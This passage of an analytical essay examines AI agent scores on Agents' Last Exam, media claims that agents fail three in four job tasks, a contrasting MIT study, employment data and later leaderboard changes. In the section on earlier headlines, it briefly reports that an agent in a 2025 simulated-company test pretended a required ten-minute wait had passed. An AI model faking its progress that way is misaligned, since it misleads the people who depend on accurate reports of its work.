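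| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | Jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Period just begun |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI more capable than everyone | Ability | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not due |
| Suleyman, February 2026: most professional computer tasks fully automated | Tasks | February to August 2027 | Not due |
| Altman, as he recalled it in May 2026: more entry-level jobs eliminated | Jobs | By May 2026 | Withdrawn |
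| PYMNTS's version: agents replace people in most knowledge jobs | Jobs | July 2027 to July 2028 | Not due, forecaster not named |

Such predictions were common among people who run AI companies, and some other executives made them too, though Sun's word "everywhere" slightly overstates it. Angelo mentions Jim Farley of Ford, who said AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. But Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout would be*, found no agreement among the business leaders who met there in January. According to ITC.ua, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had been more cautious than Amodei a year earlier.

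### Tasks, jobs and staff

These forecasts make three kinds of claim: that AI can do most of the tasks in a job, that it can do the whole job, and that employers will cut staff. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

In Amodei's 90% example, AI does most of a job's tasks but not the whole job. He used the example again in May 2026, at an event for the financial industry. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects it to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal work gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the country might end up needing more lawyers.

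Amodei then said this might fail because AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and an economy under that much strain may not adjust in time. Lichtenberg adds that overall growth doesn't protect everyone. Partners at a law firm could do well while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do. Amodei also said that companies can choose between doing the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with what they have.

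Companies can also cut staff to offset the cost of AI, in which case workers lose their jobs to AI in some sense, even if no agent can do those jobs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people after planning at least $125 billion in capital spending on AI for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI is expensive and layoffs can offset the cost. She also said that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any staff cuts.

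Agents' Last Exam provides direct evidence about how well AI agents perform tasks. Its scores apply to whole jobs only with some further assumptions, and they are of very little use for predicting what employers will decide.

### From a failed task to a worker who can't be replaced

The July coverage implies that agents can't replace workers because they fail three in four job tasks. That conclusion would follow easily if the tasks added up to a job, people were known to do better under the same conditions, employers used agents without human help, and a score from June 2026 settled a question about 2027.

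The exam's tasks come from professionals, but nobody chose them to match how professionals spend their time. Sun and colleagues write that they didn't select industries by economic ranking, so a field with a few thousand workers can count as much as one with a million. An employer who wanted to know how much of an accounting department's week agents could handle would need tasks that are weighted by hours and include meetings and phone calls.

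The paper's description of manufacturing shows some of what a single task leaves out. Planners choose the machines, programmers write the cutting instructions, controls engineers write the safety logic, and quality engineers write the inspection procedures. If the inspection record shows that a part has drifted out of specification, the work can return to an earlier stage. ALE tests individual steps in this process, such as writing the cutting instructions, but not whether an agent would recognize its own mistake in an inspection report two weeks later.

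It's hard to know which way this biases the result. Much of an ordinary working day is probably easier for an AI than a project that took an expert days or weeks, but some of it, like persuading a supplier to deliver early, is probably harder.

Sun and colleagues report no scores for people doing the same tasks under the same rules (a human baseline), so the results don't show whether people would do better than AI. The experts' finished projects show only that the work is possible.

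The missing pass rate for human professionals could change what the result means. If other professionals passed 90% of the tasks, an agent at 24% would be far behind them. If they passed 40%, because five hours is too short or because people also forget required screenshots, the agent would be much closer, and "far from human level" would be a poor description of the overall score. The higher figure seems more likely for people given a normal amount of time. The Remote Labor Index, which does compare AI with human work, supports this to some extent, since Fable 5's projects usually fell short of the human ones.

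A fair human baseline would also be hard to design. A five-hour limit is severe for a human animator but hardly matters to agents. Giving people the days or weeks that the original projects took would be more realistic, but people and agents would then work under different conditions, and running 150 tasks would become very expensive.

In the exam, nobody answers an agent's questions or tells it that a file is missing, but people in a workplace can do both. An employer deciding how many people to keep would want to know how much a person with an agent gets done.

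The Berkeley group published its results in June, eight months before the earliest deadline for Suleyman's forecast, so the results can't settle what agents will be able to do in 2027. Whether they improve enough in time depends on how fast scores rise, and OpenAI had already reported a higher score before either July article appeared.

### How much the inference can carry

The journalists' conclusion has more support than these gaps might suggest. ALE is unusually close to what the task forecasts describe. Suleyman spoke of professionals sitting at a computer, and the exam is built from finished projects by such people, in the software they use. It is also broader than earlier benchmarks. Sun and colleagues mapped 16 major ones onto ALE's 55 fields and found that together they missed 13. If agents had been close to human-level performance on most professional tasks in June, the best one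 should have passed far more than a quarter of the exam's tasks, even allowing for some harsh scoring.

The exam's strictness is also relevant to replacement because an employer who dismisses an employee loses the person who could catch an agent's errors, such as the invented numbers in the mold simulation. The exam is therefore good evidence that an unsupervised June 2026 agent couldn't take over from a worker who is responsible for entire projects.

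The main arguments on the other side are that the organizers picked hard tasks, that scores move quickly, and that an employer doesn't need to replace a whole person to employ fewer people. The last of these can be checked with some arithmetic. Suppose a team gives every project to an agent first. Someone checks each result, and the team redoes every failed project from scratch. If the agent passes a share $p$ of the projects and a check takes a fraction $c$ of the time needed to do the project, the human time per project is

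$$c + (1 - p)$$

compared with 1 for a team without an agent. With $p = 0.24$ and $c = 0.10$, this comes to 0.86, so 86 people could do the work of 100. That would be a serious cut for a company that fails to find more work for the other 14, and it's compatible with an agent that fails three in four tasks.

Under the same formula, the team saves nothing if checking takes 24% of the time needed to do the work without the agent, and it loses time if checking takes longer. Even if checking were instant and perfect, the saving couldn't exceed 24 people in 100. For one worker to do the work of three, the agent would have to pass two thirds of the projects, and checking would have to take no time. These scores therefore don't support the claim that one person with an agent can replace several colleagues.

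Real teams would do better than this because they would learn which projects to keep away from the agent, and they could repair some failed outputs instead of starting again. Their work might also be easier than the exam's. At the 38% pass rate of the Near-Term tier, if checking an output takes a tenth of the time needed to do the work, 72 people could do the work of 100. The company could then employ 72 people, or keep all 100 and find customers for the extra output. Amodei described this choice, and a benchmark can't predict which option a company will take.

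### A study where AI passed most tasks

Two months before ALE, a group at MIT published a study that seems to contradict it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI models did about 65% of text-based job tasks acceptably without human edits.

The researchers started from the same government database of job descriptions as the Berkeley group. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and wrote two examples of each. They gave each example to five models from a pool of about 40. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 1 meant starting again from scratch, and scores of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was usable without edits and "minimally sufficient", an 8 meant average quality,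 and a 9 meant superior.

(The size of the study is confusing. Fortune wrote of 41 models and more than 11,000 tasks, and the second number does appear in the paper's description of the survey. But the abstract of the first version counts over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 ratings. A revision from July draws on about 60,000 ratings.)

The 65% is for leading models in the third quarter of 2025, on tasks that take a person three to four hours. A year or so earlier it had been about 50%. Mertens and colleagues also fitted curves to the ratings of all their models, old and new, which give the chance of success for a task of a given length. These are the values for two lengths, calculated from the curves in the first version:

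| Pass mark | Task that takes a person 1 hour | Task that takes a person 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better (7 to 9) | 63% | 56% |
| Average quality or better (8 or 9) | 52% | 45% |
| Superior quality (9) | 28% | 24% |

Each column describes the same answers. For one-hour tasks, a headline writer could say that AI succeeds nearly two thirds of the time or fails nearly three quarters of the time, depending on the pass mark. At the highest mark, the MIT result looks very similar to ALE's.

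The ratings don't support Fortune's headline that AI is "still just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time, or its reporter Tristan Bove's comparison of the models to a disenchanted intern. On one-hour tasks, 63% of answers were at least minimally sufficient and 52% were at least average, so only about 11% were minimally sufficient and no better. The largest group of below-average answers needed edits or a fresh start, which is a different problem from mediocrity.

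Bove also wrote that the chance of superior work never exceeded 50%, regardless of how much time the model had. The percentage is right, but the time in the study is how long a person takes to do the task. He concluded that AI is more likely to fail when a job needs several steps, creativity or precision. But a 9 is a high mark, and an answer can fall short of it even on an easy task.

The study's main finding was that longer tasks weren't much harder. The success rate started at 60% and fell by about 8 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. This counts against PYMNTS's explanation that agents fail because they can't stay on track through long jobs, but it doesn't refute it, because the study limited answers to 700 words, which gave models little opportunity to lose track. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a much steeper decline on programming and research tasks.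 Mertens and colleagues suspect that the type of work explains the difference. METR's tasks, like ALE's, have more definite right answers than the study's.

The two studies differed in their tasks as well as their pass marks. Each MIT prompt had to contain all the information needed for the task. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes work such as opening and editing files, using software, or going back and forth with other people. ALE consists largely of such work. A model that can write a sensible plan for a mold simulation would do well in the MIT study, but ALE requires it to run the simulation and produce the right numbers. The MIT raters could also overlook small faults that a manager would tolerate, while ALE's scripts accept a fault only if an expert anticipated it and allowed for it.

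The design even affects which fields look safe, and the two studies rank law and education in opposite order. In the revised MIT results, legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and education was in the middle, at 61%. On ALE, education had the lowest scores, and legal and business tasks had some of the highest.

The MIT figures also show why tasks and jobs need separating. Models succeeded on 66.8% of the text tasks in building and grounds cleaning, but that doesn't mean AI can do two thirds of a cleaner's job, since writing is a tiny part of it. It is easier to confuse tasks with jobs in office work, where the tested tasks look like the whole job. Mertens and colleagues caution that companies may rearrange jobs instead of eliminating them, and that the study measured what AI can do, not what companies have adopted.

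Their projections are less reassuring than Fortune's intern comparison. If progress continues at the recent rate, they expect models to reach success rates on most of these tasks of 88–97% at the minimally sufficient level and 78–91% at the superior level by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. On the other hand, the newest models they tested were from 2025.

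Bove wrote that worried workers would "likely be reassured" by the study. Three months later, ynet offered its readers the same reassurance based on ALE. AI passed about two thirds of job tasks in the study Bove covered and about a quarter in ALE, so the reassurance evidently didn't depend much on the pass rate.

### What has happened to employment

Employment data are a more direct test of forecasts about jobs than any exam, and up to the summer of 2026 they showed little effect from AI.

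Angelo reported that the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 to AI, a small number in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The figure is also uncertain. If Velastegui is right, some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs that year without giving AI as a reason.

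Axios reported in May 2026 that unemployment had risen since 2023, but that Stanford researchers had found most of the increase in the sectors least exposed to AI. It also reported that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3%. Programming is what agents do best, so if they were replacing people anywhere, it should have been visible there. But openings aren't the same as employment, and a rise in openings for software engineers could hide a fall in jobs for beginners. The same article lists Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify among the companies that had connected their restructuring to AI.

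On July 24, the day PYMNTS published its article, Fortune reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a refutation of Amodei. That argument has the same weakness as PYMNTS's use of the exam. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs runs to 2030, so the labor market of mid-2026 can show only that it hadn't come true yet. McCrory's observation is still better evidence on this question than a pass rate, because it concerns jobs.

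The forecasts continued despite the exam and the labor data. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market, with different levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) used a loss over four years for the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, although a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions and isn't necessarily a prediction. In November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, again reported Amodei's warning about entry-level work. Five years from that November is late 2031, a year and a half after the deadline he gave in May 2025. If the article repeats his older remarks, the deadline moved only because the article was published later, as happened with Suleyman's 18 months.

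## What later scores did to the July headlines

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, it announced a new record on ALE, so neither July headline described the best agent then available. By late November, the leading agents were passing nearly half of a revised set of tasks, though part of that rise comes from the revision. Some scores AI companies have published since June also count partial credit, so they aren't comparable with "below 25%".

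### What OpenAI's 53.6 measures

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports "a new high of 53.6" for the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5. Someone who read this and then the College Fix headline could easily think AI had doubled its score in a month. OpenAI doesn't name the metric or the harness, and it labels the axis of its chart only "Score".

The comparison with Fable 5 is enough to work out the metric. A lead of 13.1 points puts Fable 5 at 40.5. Sun and colleagues give that model a full-pass rate of 22.0% in Claude Code, with mean scores of 63.4, 34.1 and 5.2 in the three difficulty tiers. Weighting those means by the number of tasks gives:

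$$\frac{67 \times 63.4 + 55 \times 34.1 + 38 \times 5.2}{160} \approx 39.5$$

That is close to 40.5 and far from 22.0. A small difference is expected because the tiers overlap. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reproduces the top of the June leaderboard and lists Fable 5's mean score as 40.5. The benchmark's makers confirmed the metric on July 15, when Berkeley RDI wrote that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 53.6 out of 100 and fully passed 30.6% of 152 tasks.

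The figure to compare with the July headlines is therefore 30.6%. The best pass rate had risen 6.6 points, or about ten tasks, since June, and the top-ranked agent's mean score had gone from 42.8 to 53.6. With the newer result, the College Fix would have had to write "below 31%" in its headline, and PYMNTS that agents fail about 7 in 10 tasks. Both outlets could have kept their angle, but they would have had to tell readers that the best result had improved by more than a quarter in about a month, which matters a great deal in an article about whether a forecast for 2027 will come true.

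### Old models with new scores

Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version of the task set includes many newer models and new results for some of the old ones. GPT-5.5 in Codex now has a pass rate of 26.6%, up from 24.0%, and Fable 5 in Claude Code has 25.7%, up from 22.0%. "Below 25%" is therefore no longer true even of the two models that led the table in June.

Some of these changes probably come from corrected scoring. Nine other configurations from the June table each gained 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is one task in 152. Nine agents are unlikely to have each improved by exactly one task, so the group most likely repaired a task or two and rescored the old outputs.

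That can't explain the larger changes. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released before Fable 5, went from 15.8% to 27.0%. The estimated cost of running it on all three tiers rose from about $1,900 to $4,200, and the cost for Fable 5 rose from about $2,400 to $4,900. PYMNTS had written that spending more doesn't reliably make an agent better at this work, and an earlier rerun of Codex supported that. These two reruns are evidence against it, since in each the same model in the same harness cost about twice as much to run and passed more tasks.

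But the harness may have improved between the runs. Fable 5's new score may also still be too low, because reruns aren't guaranteed to use the full-strength model, according to a note on the leaderboard.

The new runs also change how OpenAI's announcement looks. On the archived leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Fable 5 by 4.9 points of mean score, not 13.1. OpenAI may have had no better result for Fable 5 in July, but most of the lead it advertised came from a poor run by its competitor. (OpenAI's own figures also disagree slightly. The text of the announcement gives Sol 53.6, and the table at the end gives it 52.7.)

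The most outdated July claim is about the hardest tier. Several outlets had repeated Berkeley's statement that every leading agent, including Fable 5, scored 0% there. In the later run, Fable 5 passed three of the 38 tasks. More than half of the 45 configurations on the archived leaderboard have now passed at least one, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, has passed six. A score of zero no longer supports the description "far from human level", but it remains a reasonable guess about these tasks because the best score is still only 15.8%.

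### The standing in November

The current task set, version 1.1, has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on November 23. A newer top-three list, on the page for the archived version, shows GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 46.7%.

The table gives the full-pass rate and then the mean score out of 100. The top-three list has only pass rates and omits the harness names.

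| Configuration | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 26.6% / 47.9 | not listed |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 25.7% / 48.7 | not listed |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% / 53.6 | 30.3% / 48.4 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 28.3% / 51.6 | 35.2% / 63.0 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% / 59.3 | 42.6% / 73.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 38.2% / 63.2 | 43.4% / 71.6 |
| ALE-Claw, Gemini 4 Carbon | not listed | 45.9% / 77.4 |
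| GPT-6.2 Astra | not listed | 47.5% |
| Fable 5.2 | not listed | 46.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by less than one task, so a headline about which company won would have even less support than it did in June.

The best agents also now score higher on the tasks they fail. In June, the top configuration averaged about 25 points out of 100 on those tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks and has a mean score of 77.4, so the 54.1% it fails contribute 31.5 points to the mean, an average of about 58 per failed task. By the scripts' measure, the typical failure for the best agents is now more than half right, although a customer may still have to redo the work.

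Cost has fallen faster than the pass rate has risen. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks for about $570. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, now passes 25.0% of the tasks in version 1 in the same harness for an estimated $21, or about 14 cents a task. PYMNTS had used a $630 run that completed one of the 35 hardest tasks as its example of high spending without success. GPT-6 Luna passed four of the 38 tasks now in that tier for $7. An employer would still have to find out which four outputs were good, but the computing cost is no longer much of a reason not to try.

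### Better agents and an easier test

The best pass rate rose 23.5 points, from 24.0% in June to 47.5%. Comparing the scores of agents that ran on both versions gives an estimate of how much of this rise is real improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 47.5% on version 1.1 is 23.5 points above the 24.0% reported for GPT-5.5 in June. Opus 5.5 was scored on both versions, so its results help show how much of that gap is due to better agents. Rerunning and rescoring GPT-5.5 raised its score by 2.6 points, to 26.6%. Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of tasks on the same version, 11.6 points more. Its pass rate was 5.2 points higher on version 1.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 4.1 points above that. By this calculation, better agents account for 15.7 of the 23.5 points (11.6 plus 4.1).

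Using GPT-6 Astra as the link gives a lower estimate. Its score rose 8.4 points from the change of version, which leaves 12.5 points for improvement in the agents. So better agents probably account for between half and two thirds of the rise. Neither link is exact, because each relies on separate runs and an agent can pass a few more or fewer tasks by chance.

Snorkel AI doesn't explain on the leaderboard page what changed in version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's percentages work out to 52 passes on both versions, although the new one has about 30 fewer tasks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 43 passes on both. The simplest explanation is that the group dropped tasks these agents had been failing, perhaps because some were broken. Version 1.1 isn't an entirely new exam, since at least four sample tasks appear on both versions' pages, including one on reading a company's annual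 filing and one on diagnosing a failing payment system.

GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit this explanation. If the group had only removed tasks that nobody passed, Sol's rate should have risen to about 38%, but it stayed at 30% and its mean score fell by five points. Either the group changed more than that or something went wrong in Sol's second run. An outlet that looked only at Sol's scores would conclude that version 1.1 was no easier.

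A model's settings can affect its score more than the version of the exam does. GPT-5.6 Luna, run in Codex both times, had a pass rate of 30.3% on version 1 and 5.7% on version 1.1. The second run had reasoning switched off, so the model didn't work through a problem before acting.

A more serious doubt concerns training. The public tasks have been available since June, and AI companies now advertise their ALE scores, so they have a reason to train on similar work. Berkeley RDI wrote that OpenAI had made ALE the main outside benchmark in its GPT-5.6 release. Sun and colleagues had predicted this would happen to a popular test, and hoped it would make agents better at the underlying professions. It could also make agents better at ALE in particular. A set containing only new tasks would help distinguish these effects.

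### One company, two metrics

Newer scores can mislead reporters in the same way as OpenAI's 53.6. LLM Reference, a site that collects published AI scores, lists two from Google. In October, Google reported a pass rate of 39.5 for Gemini 4 Argon in ALE-Claw. In November, it reported a mean score of 75.8 for a newer model on version 1.1, using its own harness, Antigravity-CLI. Comparing the two directly would make it look as if Google had nearly doubled its result in a month, even though the scores measure different things.

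Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes both of Google's Gemini 4 models, which ran in ALE-Claw on the same 122 tasks. Argon has a pass rate of 40.2% and a mean score of 69.0. Carbon, the newer model, has a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4.

LLM Reference makes this error itself. It displays a trend of +32.60 points from October 23 to November 18, which is exactly the difference between Google's mean score of 75.8 and the 43.2 that Moonshot had reported for its Kimi model in October. Moonshot's number is close to the model's 43.4% pass rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, not its mean score of 74.4. The site warns readers to check harnesses and modes, but it ranks both numbers in one column headed "Score".

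Companies have a reason to prefer the mean score, which is always at least as high as the pass rate. In October, OpenAI reported 60.0 for GPT-6.1 Terra on version 1, without naming the harness. That is almost certainly a mean score too, since no agent on the archived leaderboard has a pass rate above 38.2%. The July coverage had the opposite bias, because it used only the stricter measure. An article that compared a company's 60 with a newspaper's 24 would combine the two biases and greatly exaggerate the progress.

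### Two earlier headlines

PYMNTS had published a very similar story, *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?*, in May 2025. It covered a test in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions built a simulated software company staffed by 17 AI agents and gave AI models 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and human resources. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24%, which PYMNTS called "a failing grade in any high school".

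Fourteen months later, the same outlet reported that the best agent had scored 26.2% on ALE. The two tests involved very different work, but a regular reader could reasonably have concluded that agents had barely improved. In the 2025 test, one agent failed because it couldn't close a pop-up window. Another had to wait ten minutes for a colleague's reply before contacting the chief executive, and it pretended the time had passed. ALE's projects are much longer, so passing a similar share of them is almost certainly progress, though nobody can calculate how much from two different tests.

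The earlier article was also better on what might change. Alongside the low score, it included the views of two researchers who had built the test. Yufan Song told PYMNTS he was confident that agents would one day complete more than 90% of the tasks, and that it was "just a matter of time". Boxuan Li said agents weren't ready to replace people in real jobs. In July 2026, PYMNTS printed an old forecast from the AI industry but no view from the researchers on how quickly the score might rise.

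The second story concerns the Remote Labor Index, which is built from freelance projects. Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported on October 31 that the best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, had produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* reported that the 240 projects had paid human freelancers $143,991 and that Manus would have earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, so the projects it completed paid less than average.

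Both headlines contain the word "still", which implies that the researchers had measured the same thing before and found no change, but the index was new. Tech Brew also compared the score with Dario Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs and left out that he had limited it to entry-level ones. PYMNTS later broadened the forecast it used in much the same way. But Tech Brew included a warning from the lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, that "things could look very different in five years".

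Fable 5 later scored 15.8% on the index, according to the Center for AI Safety, more than six times the 2.5% that both articles reported. The rise took about a year at most. Semafor's wording has held up better than its figure, because an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects still fails at most of them.

The figures from ALE went out of date sooner. "Below 25%" was true of the best agent for about a month after the June announcement and was already out of date when The College Fix used it. "Fail 3 out of 4" was slightly wrong when PYMNTS published it and is badly wrong now, since the best agent fails 52.5% of version 1.1. Even on the original version, Opus 5.5 fails only 61.8%.

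### Corrections and repeats

The College Fix last edited its article on the morning of July 20, about 13 hours after publishing it, according to the timestamps in a stored copy of the page. The headline in that copy still has "below 25%", although Berkeley's newsletter had included the 30.6% result five days before the edit.

The College Fix reported the June study's overall score correctly, and news sites don't usually rewrite a story each time a new model comes out, so a dated note with the newer result would have been enough. PYMNTS had a stronger reason to correct its story, because it printed figures that Sun and colleagues had replaced six weeks earlier.

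The organizers haven't kept everything current either. On November 23, Snorkel AI's version 1.1 page had a chart of the best result in each harness, with Codex at 25% and Claude Code at 15.8%, while the leaderboard on the same page had them at 42.6% and 43.4%. The chart's numbers evidently date from June, and a reporter who used them could unknowingly repeat the July story.

A reporter could also accurately reuse the PYMNTS headline "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" today, for the same readers in finance departments, by citing a different test. On SnorkelFinance 2.0, a test of financial analysis and compliance listed on the same page, the best model completes 25.1% of the tasks on its first attempt. Benchmark makers look for work that current agents mostly fail, because developers learn little from a test that agents already pass. There will therefore usually be a new test with a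 best score of about a quarter, however much agents improve. Only repeated scores on the same tasks can show whether they have improved.
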